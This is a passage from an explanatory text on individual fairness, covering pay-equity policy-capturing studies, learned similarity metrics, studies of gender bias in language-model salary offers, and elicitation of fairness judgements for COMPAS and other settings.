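| Payroll audit clerk | 5 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Toll collector | 9 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

The data entry operator was badly underpaid on every line, including the one with no correction for sex, which is strong evidence that the state was not following even its own implicit policy for this job. The white men's line puts the job highest, probably in part because it has no penalty for repetitive work. The toll collector was overpaid by two or three grades by the standard of all the state's jobs and by more than one grade on the adjusted line, but underpaid by more than one grade by the standard of white men's jobs.

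The study's margins of error do not measure this disagreement. The researchers repeated the analysis ten times, each time leaving out a different part of the sample, to see how much a job's predicted grade depended on which employees had answered. For an account clerk, the adjusted line predicted grade 8.1, plus or minus 0.9. For the payroll audit clerk, the margin was under a tenth of a grade, yet changing to the white men's line moved that job by more than a full grade. The equations that explained nearly 90% of the variation still typically missed a job's actual grade by about two and a half grades, which is more than the average underpayment on the adjusted line. As in Washington, the average over many jobs is good evidence of a pattern, but the figure for one job is much weaker evidence.

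Steinberg and colleagues saw practical reasons to favour each of the two corrected lines. The white men's line was easy to explain to the public, and Minnesota had used men's jobs as its standard. But raising women's jobs to that line while leaving mixed jobs alone would make the mixed jobs the worst paid in the state. The adjusted line treated all jobs together but was hard to explain to people without statistical training.

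When the union's newspaper covered the findings in *Two major studies find thousands of state jobs undervalued, underpaid* (1985), the union and the state agreed to use the findings as a basis for corrections. A state task force later used the study's database to regrade jobs. According to The Public Sector's *Comp worth adjustments enable thousands to share in millions* (1987), a worker whose job rose one grade could expect a raise of at least 3%, and one whose job rose five grades could expect at least 9%, subject to a ceiling. Five grades were worth about 28% in salary, so the minimum raise covered only about a third of the difference.

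### A learned metric can approve the discount it copied

The keyboard example also shows what happens when someone builds a similarity metric from past decisions and then uses it to check those decisions. Take the men's job at (2, 0), which pays 120, and the women's job at (2, 4), which pays 100. Under the weights that produced the fitted equation, 10 for education and −5 for keyboard work, the distance between the jobs is

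|10(2 − 2) − 5(0 − 4)| = 20

The gap in pay is also 20, so the employer satisfies the Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. Under the employer's true valuation of job content, which gives keyboard work no weight, the distance is 0 and any gap violates the condition. An auditor who learned the metric from the pay would therefore clear this employer and any other whose pay the equation fitted perfectly.

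A lender that learned a metric from its past approvals would face the same risk. Suppose its loan officers used to turn down applicants from one ethnic group, and most members of the group banked with the same small credit union. A metric fitted to those decisions would treat that credit union's customers as very different from everyone else. Deleting the column for ethnicity would not prevent this. In the pay example, leaving sex out of the regression caused it to assign the whole discount to keyboard work.

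Keeping the sensitive column while fitting the weights and neutralising it when making decisions works better, but only if the groups overlap. The lender would need past applicants from the group who banked elsewhere, or other people who used the credit union. Where segregation was nearly complete, as the plaintiffs said it was at Westinghouse's Trenton plant, the few exceptions provide all the evidence, and they may be unusual in other ways. Some algorithms instead remove from a learned metric the directions most closely tied to sex or race, but someone must still decide which of the associated differences are legitimate.

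Some evidence from business shows that a formal system can leave an old order of pay almost intact. Rosenbaum, in *Jobs, Job Status, and Women's Gains From Affirmative Action*, used the personnel records of a large corporation that introduced job evaluation in 1972 for foremen and higher ranks. Among foremen's jobs that existed in both years, the correlation between average pay in 1969 and in 1972 was 0.92, almost as high as the 0.95 between 1965 and 1969. He warned that job evaluation might "legitimate traditional values under the mask of scientific procedure". A stable ranking does not prove that the ranking was unfair, and plans whose weights come from a committee can also preserve an existing ranking. But the figures show that adopting a formal method did not by itself amount to a reassessment of what jobs were worth.

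The set of jobs in that corporation also changed quickly. Of the foremen's jobs that existed in 1962 or 1969, only 54% existed in both years. An employer that learns weights from one year's jobs will soon have to use them to rate jobs that were not in the original data.

Policy-capturing is much safer as a description of existing pay than as a standard for fair pay. Before the study, nobody in New York had to defend paying nothing extra for data entry, because no document showed that the state did this. Once the weights were published, the union could dispute them.

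### Language models and salary offers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of human writing, and some employers use them to assess applicants. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether such models treat men and women alike when only the name or pronouns on a résumé change. They gave seven models 120 résumés and asked each model to act as a hiring manager. They asked in separate requests how qualified the candidate was on a scale of 1 to 10, whether to hire the candidate, and how much pay to offer.

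Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, and the models rated them as better qualified in almost all the tests. Yet most of the models offered them less money. The largest gap was in consulting jobs, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents, and GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions to this pattern. Instructing the models to be fair or to explain their answers did not reliably remove the differences.

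The two résumés were identical apart from the name or pronouns, so any metric that ignores those puts them at distance zero, and any systematic difference in pay violates the Lipschitz condition, as GE's two-thirds rule did. The experiment also shows that a learned system can rate women as slightly more qualified than men and still usually offer them lower salaries, so a firm's metric would rank them differently depending on whether it was built from the models' qualification scores or their salary offers.

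The study is weaker evidence about policy-capturing itself. Gerszberg and colleagues did not trace the lower offers to old salaries in the models' training data, and because the job content was the same in every pair, they could not test whether the models undervalued the content of women's work. The study also grew out of a 2024 thesis and used models from that period, but newer models still recommend lower pay for women. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), four models recommended $5,820 more on average for men than for women with identical qualifications, and the gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

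An experiment by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, is closer to the keyboard example. They gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in names, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, so that a woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one. The models' average salary estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

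In a smaller test with 300 of the résumés, the researchers changed the descriptions and the names separately. The male-coded wording raised the salary in every case they tried, for both men's and women's names. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The researchers chose the wording themselves, so they could not tell from this test how often real résumés differ in this way. But an employer who deleted the names and pronouns would remove only part of the difference, because the models would still offer less to a candidate whose résumé used the words people tend to use about women.

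## Asking jurors to judge defendants: learning similarity from people's ratings

New York learned its weights from pay decisions it had already made. Researchers can instead collect new judgements and learn a metric from those. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried this in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, with people who had served on American juries.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and judges across the United States use it when deciding on bail. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the scores and records of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Wang and colleagues drew 200 of these defendants at random. They used Prolific, a website that finds people for paid surveys, to recruit 29 Americans who reported jury service, then excluded nine who failed attention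 checks or finished too quickly.

The remaining 20 saw each defendant's demographic details and criminal history. They rated how likely the person was to commit another crime within two years, on a five-point scale, then said whether they would grant bail and how confident they were in that decision. The survey took about 71 minutes on average, or 21 seconds per defendant.

### Turning ratings into distances

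Jurors rated defendants individually, and the researchers inferred the comparisons from those ratings. Two defendants with the same risk rating counted as similar, and any other pair as dissimilar. This saves a great deal of work, since 200 ratings yield 19,900 pairs.

They then used three existing methods to fit a Mahalanobis distance to the ratings. The first pulls each defendant towards neighbours with the same rating and pushes those with different ratings out of the neighbourhood. The second spreads dissimilar pairs as far apart as it can while keeping similar pairs close. Both ignore the order of the ratings, so a 1 and a 5 count as no more different than a 4 and a 5. The third uses the order by comparing defendants three at a time. If A is rated 2, B is rated 3 and C is rated 5, then A should be nearer to B than to C.

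The researchers trained each method on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, averaging the results over ten repetitions. They compared the methods with two distances that do not use the ratings. One is the straight-line distance between defendants' features. The other corrects for correlation, so that two features that rise and fall together do not count twice.

The first test predicted a defendant's rating from those of the five nearest defendants, and the learned metrics were only slightly better than the two simple distances. The second test counted how many held-out triplets each metric put in the wrong order, and the learned metrics were clearly better.

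Wang and colleagues also ran the triplet test on the COMPAS tool's own scores. Straight-line distance got 40% of the triplets wrong, and the learned metric got 37% to 39% wrong. On triplets with a wider gap in scores, the error rates were 35% and about 30%. The paper describes these gains as large, but most are no bigger than the margins of 3 to 6 points that it reports.

### What the jurors were paid to predict

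The bail answers show how little a risk rating settles. For each rating, this table gives the share of defendants to whom jurors granted bail:

| Juror's risk rating | Average juror | Most lenient juror | Strictest juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 95.6% | 0% |
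| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0% |

One juror released about three-quarters of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, and another released none. Some of this difference may come from the cases, because jurors did not all give the top rating to the same defendants. But jurors can also agree about risk and disagree about whether to release the defendant. A metric learned only from the risk ratings puts two defendants with the same rating close together, whichever of these jurors rated them.

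The survey asked jurors who would reoffend, not which defendants deserved the same treatment. Each bail answer that matched what the defendant later did added 10 cents to the juror's bonus, and each wrong answer took 10 cents away. At the jurors' average accuracy of 62.4%, the bonus came to about $5, on top of a fee of £8.50. The bonus applied to the bail answers, while the metrics were learned from the risk ratings, but those ratings were predictions too.

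Suppose a juror believes that police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, and so discounts a Black defendant's long arrest record. The data count a new arrest as reoffending, so the juror loses money if the police arrest that defendant again. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming people's judgements contain the fairness metric those people believe in, but their experiment could not test this assumption. They learned a metric of perceived risk, much as policy-capturing measures what an employer pays for.

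### Asking how to treat a pair

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked about treatment directly. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the same ProPublica data and asked whether a system that predicts reoffending should treat the two equally. The students saw each person's age, sex, race and record, but not whether the person had reoffended. The researchers gave them no guidance about fairness, so a student who distrusted arrest records could discount them.

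The algorithm searches for the most accurate prediction rule that keeps the predicted probabilities for each pair the student marked as equal within a tolerance γ of each other. If γ is 0, the two probabilities must be identical, and if γ is 1, the student's answers have no effect. The algorithm does not learn a metric from these answers, but in terms of the Lipschitz condition, each marked pair is at distance γ and the student has set no limit on the other pairs.

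With no constraints, the best rule was wrong about 32% of the defendants. The strictest sets of answers raised this to 50%, the same as random guessing. Some students' answers barely reduced accuracy, while with others', the best option was to mix the best unconstrained rule with random guesses. Error generally rose with the number of pairs a student marked (a correlation of 0.69). But among students who each imposed about 16 constraints, error rates still differed by nearly 8 percentage points at a γ of 0.3, so the choice of pairs also mattered.

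Together the students produced 1,432 constraints. Jung and colleagues found that they could match the accuracy of the unconstrained rule while violating only about a quarter of these, so the students' views of fairness conflicted with accuracy for only a minority of pairs. These figures come from the same records the researchers used to fit the algorithm, and the students were not people whom COMPAS scores affect, as the researchers acknowledged.

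Their framework can also record that one person should do at least as well as another, although the students said only whether to treat a pair equally. A distance cannot express this, because it is the same in both directions. Under Washington's job evaluation, the secretary's job scored 121 points more than the traffic guide's. A distance of 121 would limit the pay gap equally in either direction, so the state could still pay the secretary less than the guide.

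### A graph instead of a metric

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, also thought it unrealistic to ask people for exact distances. Their example is a university hiring researchers. Successful machine learning researchers collect more citations than successful programming languages researchers. An expert may know that a particular machine learning researcher and a less-cited programming languages researcher are equally strong, but be unable to express this as a formula.

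The expert can still link the two. Lahoti and colleagues call a set of such links a fairness graph, which need only cover a sample of people. Their method uses a formula to calculate new coordinates for everyone from the ordinary data. It tries to place people close together if their data are similar or if they are linked, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much the links count. An ordinary prediction algorithm then makes predictions from the new coordinates. The same formula applies to newcomers, so nobody has to judge them.

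If people cannot fairly compare members of two groups, the method ranks each group separately and links those at the same level, such as the top tenth of each. A firm with separate pay plans for shop and office could use this to compare a clerk with a machinist. But the firm would have to assume that the top tenth of office jobs is worth as much as the top tenth of shop jobs, and the clerk wants to know whether that is true.

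Lahoti and colleagues applied this approach to COMPAS using the tool's own risk scores, not human comparisons of defendants. They ranked Black defendants and all others separately by score, then linked people at the same level in each ranking, whatever their true risk. Their other real dataset included people's opinions. It covered about 2,000 American communities, and for some 1,500 of them the researchers collected residents' star ratings for crime and safety. The method made predictions for linked communities more alike, which none of the rival methods did, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. On a scale where 100% means identical predictions for every linked pair, it scored 68% with all the ratings and 59% with a tenth of them. The researchers acknowledged that the ratings may have been biased, because residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhoods.

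### How far people agree

Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pairs. Shah (2026) did this with COMPAS defendants in *Elicited Adaptation*. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, answering the question "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" The instructions defined similar defendants as comparable enough that significantly different risk scores would be unfair. The profiles left out race, but the task heading named the group.

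Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two annotators agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. If annotators called half the pairs similar, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators disagreed on about 23% of pairs. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers, so the minority's views did not affect it.

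In a second study, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each looked at 200 pairs of defendants who were similar under the fitted distance, and said whether the gap between the two risk scores a model had given them was acceptable. Shah then estimated the largest gap each respondent would reliably accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.035 for the Black respondents and 0.060 for the white respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because Black respondents judged only Black defendants and white respondents only white ones. The differences within each panel were larger. The middle half of the Black respondents had limits between 0.02 and 0.10, and the middle half of the white respondents between 0.035 and 0.178.

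Agreement looks higher when the pairs are easier to judge. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, studied software that removes toxic comments. They used other software to rewrite online comments that mentioned one group, such as Christians, so that they mentioned another. Nine workers judged each of 720 pairs, and in 83% to 86% of their answers, they said that treating the two comments differently would be unfair.

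The researchers then trained a model on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict such answers. On new pairs, its best version was about as accurate as a rule that labelled every pair "treat them alike", which was right 78.8% of the time. When pairs that deserved different treatment counted as much as the others, the model did better, scoring 66.7% against the rule's 50%. Individual answers were also unreliable. Dorner and colleagues picked 500 doubtful pairs that a worker had labelled "alike" and the model had predicted to be alike, and asked two more workers about each. The new majority reversed the first answer in 47% of cases.

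Some of the disagreement is between social groups. In *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 annotators judged 1,500 of the most contentious of these comment pairs. Annotators whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds than university graduates of accepting different treatment. For example, if 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high school group would. Politics and age also made a difference, but the annotators' race and gender had no detectable effect on their own opinions. Models trained on different groups' answers also performed differently, although a model trained on one group's answers was not generally best at predicting that group's answers. Whoever recruits the arbiters can therefore influence the metric even if the questions stay the same.

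### Do opposite labels for similar defendants look unfair?

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested whether race, sex or age belongs in a similarity metric for defendants. They took 14 pairs of defendants with closely matching criminal histories from Maryland court records. A model had labelled one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. They randomly divided 234 participants into four groups. One group saw only the criminal histories, and the others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. If the two defendants in a pair were similar, the opposite labels should have looked unfair.

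Most votes called them fair:

| What participants saw | Votes calling the opposite labels fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Also race | 55.9% |
| Also sex | 54.2% |
| Also age | 58.5% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps participants did not consider the pairs similar enough. In one pair, both defendants had 15 arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. Or perhaps participants did not mind if similar people received different labels. The votes do not distinguish between these explanations, which is a weakness of asking about a metric and the treatment together.

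Participants' written comments were more informative. Of the 66 that mentioned age, 62% used it to justify the different labels, often arguing that a younger person has more years left to commit crimes. Only 13 mentioned race, and none used it to justify a vote of "fair". Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the metric should include age and sex but not race. They relied on the comments and on legal arguments, since the votes did not show an effect of any of the three. They also paid bonuses to bring answers into line with common sense, which may have discouraged people from giving unusual views.

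Most of these participants were survey workers with no stake in the decisions. Dorner and colleagues expected experts and people directly affected to disagree less. The little evidence available does not support this, and professional job evaluators disagreed too. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a tool that assesses the risk of child abuse. When these participants compared individual cases, they agreed little in most scenarios. The sample is too small to show how common such disagreement is, but these were the kind of people a public agency would consult.

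In *EARN Fairness* (2024), lay people discussed several measures of fairness, using credit decisions as an example. Six liked the idea of comparing themselves with similar people, while five objected that nobody can define or measure similarity objectively.

### What it costs to satisfy everyone

Averaging answers or taking a majority vote overrules somebody. Meeting every panel's demands at once avoids this, and Shah calculated how much it can change the scores. Suppose defendants A, B, C and D have risk scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. One panel judges A similar to B and C similar to D, and says similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.17. A second panel applies the same limit only to B and C.

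| Scores that satisfy | A | B | C | D | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the original scores) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | none |
| First panel | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Second panel | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Both panels | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Satisfying either panel alone requires a change of 0.08, but satisfying both requires three times as much. Together, their demands form a chain from A to D, so A and D can differ by at most 0.5, although neither panel judged them similar. With n people, satisfying every panel can require up to n − 1 times as much change as satisfying the most demanding one.

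A tool's owner can also comply much more easily, by moving every score closer to 0.5. Shah trained a model on the COMPAS data and checked it against the limits from the survey, using slightly different features from those the annotators had judged. About 22% of similar pairs had scores too far apart. Retraining the model to respect the limits reduced this to 3.4% and lowered its accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. Shah then moved each of the original model's scores nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. This removed all the violations, and accuracy remained at 68.1% because every defendant's score was still on the same side of 0.5.

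Compressing the scores made them much less informative. A standard measure of error in predicted probabilities rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that comes from giving everybody a score of 0.5. But a court that detained everyone above 0.5 would detain the same people as before, so it would still detain one defendant of a similar pair and not the other.

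## Algorithms that learn a similarity metric by questioning an expert

In the experiments with jurors, students and survey workers, researchers collected answers and then looked for a rule that fitted them. Another group of computer scientists starts from theory. They assume that an expert can tell who is similar to whom but cannot write down a formula, and they try to prove how many answers, and to which questions, an algorithm needs to recover the expert's metric.

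### Many easy questions and a few hard ones

Ilvento calls this expert a human fairness arbiter. The arbiter has no explicit biases, answers honestly and knows the field, as an experienced admissions officer might. A triplet question asks whether applicant a is more like b or more like c. A numerical question asks how far apart two applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1. Few people are used to putting numbers on similarity, and it gets harder to keep the numbers consistent as more are given, so Ilvento looked for a way to ask mostly triplet questions.

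The solution uses the fact that the Lipschitz condition only sets upper limits. If a metric understates every distance, any system that satisfies it also satisfies the true metric. Ilvento calls such an understated metric a submetric. The simplest one picks a single person r, the representative, and measures everybody else against r:

dᵣ(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.3 apart, since otherwise the route from r to y through x would be shorter than the direct one. This method requires distances to satisfy this rule, the triangle inequality, but Dwork and colleagues did not require it of their metrics.

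The algorithm uses triplet questions to sort everyone by distance from r, which takes about 10,000 questions for 1,000 applicants. It then asks the arbiter for the distances from r to the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen tolerance, it cuts the list in half and repeats the process with each half. Otherwise it assigns the smaller distance to everyone in that part of the list. With a tolerance of 0.1, about 140 numerical answers are always enough, whereas asking about every pair would take 499,500.

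Using a single representative, r, can make applicants seem more alike than they are. Two applicants who are both 0.4 from r get a distance of 0, although they may be as much as 0.8 apart. Understating distances is safe for the applicants but can make the metric useless, because a system that must treat everyone identically cannot choose among them. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest distance they give for each pair, which never exceeds the true distance.

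Ilvento proves that a random set of representatives works if enough people have close neighbours. In one of the paper's examples, 31% of the population have at least 4% of the others within a distance of 0.1. By Ilvento's formula, about 155 representatives would be enough, with 95% probability. But each representative needs its own sorted list, so 1,000 applicants would take about 1.5 million triplet questions. The guarantee also covers only some pairs, and in this example it covers none unless nearly half of all pairs are more than 0.6 apart. Ilvento calls these guarantees conservative and suggests choosing each new representative based on the earlier ones.

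To handle new applicants, whom the arbiter has never seen, Ilvento also assumes that an ordinary algorithm can learn from people's recorded data to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is within 0.3 of a given representative. Combining the answers for several cutoffs gives a rounded distance. The proof assumes that an application file contains enough information to answer such questions.

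Ilvento, however, gives a reason to hope that the metric is much simpler than a student's file. An admissions officer cannot hold years of grades, essays and recommendations in mind while comparing two students, and probably compares them on a few qualities, such as talent and work ethic.

### Removing differences that should not count

An expert may find it easier to say which people are comparable than to compare distances. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) starts from groups of people, or of words, that ought to be treated the same, so any large differences within a group must be irrelevant to the task. The first method finds the directions in which the members of each group differ most and removes them from the data before measuring distance. This produces a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix K gives those directions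 zero weight.

Suppose an expert in the invented keyboard example says that the men's job with education level 2 and no keyboard work is comparable to the women's job with education level 2 and keyboard level 4. The jobs differ only in keyboard work, so the method removes keyboard work from the metric, and the distance between the jobs becomes 0. The employer's pay gap of 20 now violates the Lipschitz condition, although it satisfied the condition under the metric fitted to past pay.

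The method depends on the expert matching jobs well. If the expert instead pairs the same men's job with a women's job at education level 3 and keyboard level 4, the method removes a mixture of four parts keyboard work to one part education. Two jobs that differ only by four levels of keyboard work are then about 0.97 apart instead of 0, and two that differ only by four levels of education are 3.88 apart instead of 4.

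More pairs of the same kind would not correct this. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on the error with two parts. One shrinks as the data grow. The other stays the same, and is

1 / (R − 1)

where R compares the variation within the groups that should not count with the rest of the variation there. If R is 11, this part is 0.1. If R is 2, it is 1, which is as wrong as an estimate of this kind can be, so the guarantee is empty.

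For less tidy judgements, they offer a second method that uses pairs the expert has marked as comparable or not. It assumes the expert calls a pair comparable with probability 2 / (1 + exp(d²)), where d² is the squared distance. This probability is 100% at a squared distance of 0, 54% at 1 and 9% at 3. The algorithm picks the K that makes the expert's answers most probable.

They tested both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and tend to pick up prejudices from the text they are trained on. They used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as the comparable group, since software that screens résumés should treat all names alike. They then checked seven unwanted associations, such as one between African-American names and unpleasant words. Each method made five of the seven too weak to detect. Useful associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant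 words, remained.

Someone still had to decide how many directions to remove. The first method passed five tests when it removed 50 directions, four when it removed 3, and only three when it removed 10. The association of men with mathematics and women with the arts remained in every version, perhaps because a list of names contains little information about it.

Their other test used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and no expert took part. Mukherjee and colleagues called a man and a woman comparable if they were in the same income bracket, and called any two people in different brackets incomparable. Finally, they removed the direction most closely tied to gender. The resulting predictions changed less often when they altered a person's marital status, and balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to about 79%. But under this definition, a woman who earned $45,000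 for the same work as a man on $55,000 counts as incomparable to him, so the labels bring back the problem of learning from past pay.

### An overseer who only objects

A regulator may be able to recognise an unfair decision without being able to describe a fair system in advance. Gillen, Jung and colleagues built an algorithm for this case in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018). In each round, a lender sees k applicants and sets each one's chance of a loan. The regulator then identifies every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance between the two applicants allows, but doesn't say by how much.

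The algorithm keeps a guess for the distance between each pair of applicants. It solves a linear program to find the most profitable chances to give applicants within the limits set by these guesses. If the overseer objects to a pair, the guess was too large and the algorithm lowers it. If the gap between two applicants' chances was exactly as wide as the guess allowed and the overseer did not object, the true distance must be at least that large, so the algorithm may raise the guess. If the gap was narrower and the overseer did not object, the algorithm leaves the guess unchanged because the lack of an objection does not show whether the guess is accurate.

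Gillen and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis distance. They prove that the number of violations larger than a tolerance ε stays below a limit proportional to

k² × m² × log(m/ε)

where m is the number of features. The limit does not depend on how long the lender stays in business, and the lender's profits approach those of the best fair policy. But with 10 applicants a round and 20 features, k² × m² is already 40,000, so a small lender might never reach the point at which the guarantee helps. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, a later paper, needs no particular form of distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) proves that violations become rarer as a share of all decisions, even though the auditor still gives no numbers.

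An overseer in this scheme has to see the probabilities, which a refused applicant cannot. The overseer also has to be alert, because the algorithm treats any decision the overseer doesn't object to as acceptable. If the overseer never notices that a lender gives worse terms to customers of one credit union, the algorithm will gradually learn to count those customers as different from everyone else.

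### A random sample of distances

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) use a panel of experts to supply distances for a small random sample of pairs of people, without trying to learn the metric itself. The distances may be noisy, as long as the errors average to zero. The metric may take any form, and may even depend on facts the lender is not allowed to see, such as race.

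In return, the guarantee is weaker. No sample can protect every pair, so Kim and colleagues protect sets of pairs. For each set S in a large collection, they require that

average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ

where f(x) is the prediction for person x, from −1 to 1, and τ is a small allowance.

The choice of sets matters. Suppose the only set compares all applicants of one race with all applicants of another, and the average distance is large because the first group has better credit overall. A lender could then approve unqualified members of the first group ahead of qualified members of the second. A set that compares the qualified members of both groups would reveal this. Kim and colleagues therefore want the collection to contain every set that a simple rule can define, such as a short list of conditions on the data.

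Adding sets takes little extra expert time. If each set contains at least 5% of the sampled pairs and τ is 0.1, a thousand sets require about 20,000 distances from the expert and a million require about 34,000, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves out.

This kind of guarantee only partly protects any one person. Suppose the pairs in a set are on average 0.02 apart and τ is 0.03. Then the average gap in predictions is at most 0.05, so at least three-quarters of the pairs have a gap of no more than 0.2. The rest may have a larger gap, and nobody in the set can know whether their pair is one of them. The guarantee would suit Westinghouse's assemblers, who complained about a pattern affecting a whole class of jobs, better than a single applicant with a grievance.

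### Learning from triplets alone

Olson and colleagues avoid numerical questions entirely and let the expert make mistakes. Every question is a triplet, such as whether X-ray i is more like X-ray j or X-ray k in its signs of pneumonia. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things by comparing two at a time:

P(expert names j) = exp(d²(i, k)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

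Suppose the squared distance from i to j is 1 and the squared distance from i to k is 3. The expert correctly names j with probability e³ / (e¹ + e³), or about 88%. If both squared distances were 2, the expert would be equally likely to name j or k. The probability depends only on the difference, so squared distances of 11 and 13 would also give 88%.

The distance is again a Mahalanobis distance with an unknown matrix K, and Olson and colleagues assume that K has low rank. A point plan has rank one, because it reduces every job to a single total. A matrix of rank 3 reduces each person to three totals, and the distance between two people is the straight-line distance between their totals. This fits Ilvento's admissions officer, who compares students on a few qualities. With 20 features, a general K has 210 separate entries, while a K of rank 3 can be written as AA′, where A is a 20 × 3 table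 of 60 numbers.

The algorithm searches for the A that makes the expert's answers most probable. Each answer adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the squared distance to the rejected option minus the squared distance to the chosen one. For the triplet above, the penalty is 0.13 if the expert names j and 2.13 if the expert names k. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the numbers in A by a small step in the direction that lowers the average penalty fastest.

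From a bad starting point, gradient descent may be slow or settle on a wrong answer. Olson and colleagues therefore begin with a rough estimate:

1. For each person i, the answers rank everyone else by distance from i. A method called Rank Centrality turns them into a random walk among the other people that spends more time on those the expert placed further away. The logarithm of that time gives the squared distance, apart from an unknown constant.
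2. Subtracting averages removes the constants.
3. A standard matrix calculation, which finds the few directions that best account for these distances, gives the starting values for A.

This is the spectral step, named after the spectrum of a matrix. Olson and colleagues prove that it lands close enough to the true A for gradient descent to work well from there. After T steps with n people, the error in the estimate of K is at most proportional to

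e⁻ᵀ + 1/n

The first term soon becomes negligible. The second shrinks only as n, the number of people the expert is asked about, grows. The theorem assumes that the expert answers a fixed share of all possible triplets, so doubling n halves the second term but multiplies the number of answers needed by eight.

The model also has no separate parameter for how careful the expert is. Under the formula, an expert who names j 98% of the time sees a gap of about 4 between the squared distances instead of 2. Two experts with the same opinions could therefore produce different metrics, with the more careful expert's metric putting everybody further apart. The Lipschitz condition would then allow larger differences in treatment. Ilvento's numerical questions would fix the scale, but Olson and colleagues doubt that people can answer them well. Without those questions, somebody has to set the constant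 in the condition some other way.

### Experiments with a simulated expert

In the experiments, a computer answered the questions instead of a human expert. Olson and colleagues took 120 individuals with 20 features each, either invented or drawn from real records on employment, credit card default, diabetes and other subjects. They generated a random matrix K of rank 3, treated it as the true matrix, and simulated the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. They used about half of all possible triplets, or roughly 840,000 answers. A human expert who took ten seconds over each would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

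After 200 steps of gradient descent, the estimated K was close to the true one in every setting. The researchers then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and checked them under the true one, using two measures. The error ratio compares the network's error on a person with its error on a nearby point chosen to make it do badly, and a value near 1 is good. The worst-pair ratio, taken directly from the Lipschitz condition, is the largest value, over all pairs, of the difference in outputs divided by the distance.

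| Data | Error ratio, estimated metric | Error ratio, true metric | Worst pair, estimated metric | Worst pair, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, mildly correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Community crime | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

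The error ratios under the two metrics differ by less than 1% on every dataset except community crime, where they differ by 6%. The worst-pair ratios differ by 1% to 160%. Olson and colleagues prefer the error ratio because the worst-pair ratio depends on a single pair, and a small mistake in a tiny distance can change it enormously. That is a good reason to distrust the worst-pair ratio as a summary, but individual fairness is meant to hold for every pair. With the correlated invented features, an auditor using the estimated metric would have found the worst violation to be about half its true size.

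### Filling in the pairs nobody judged

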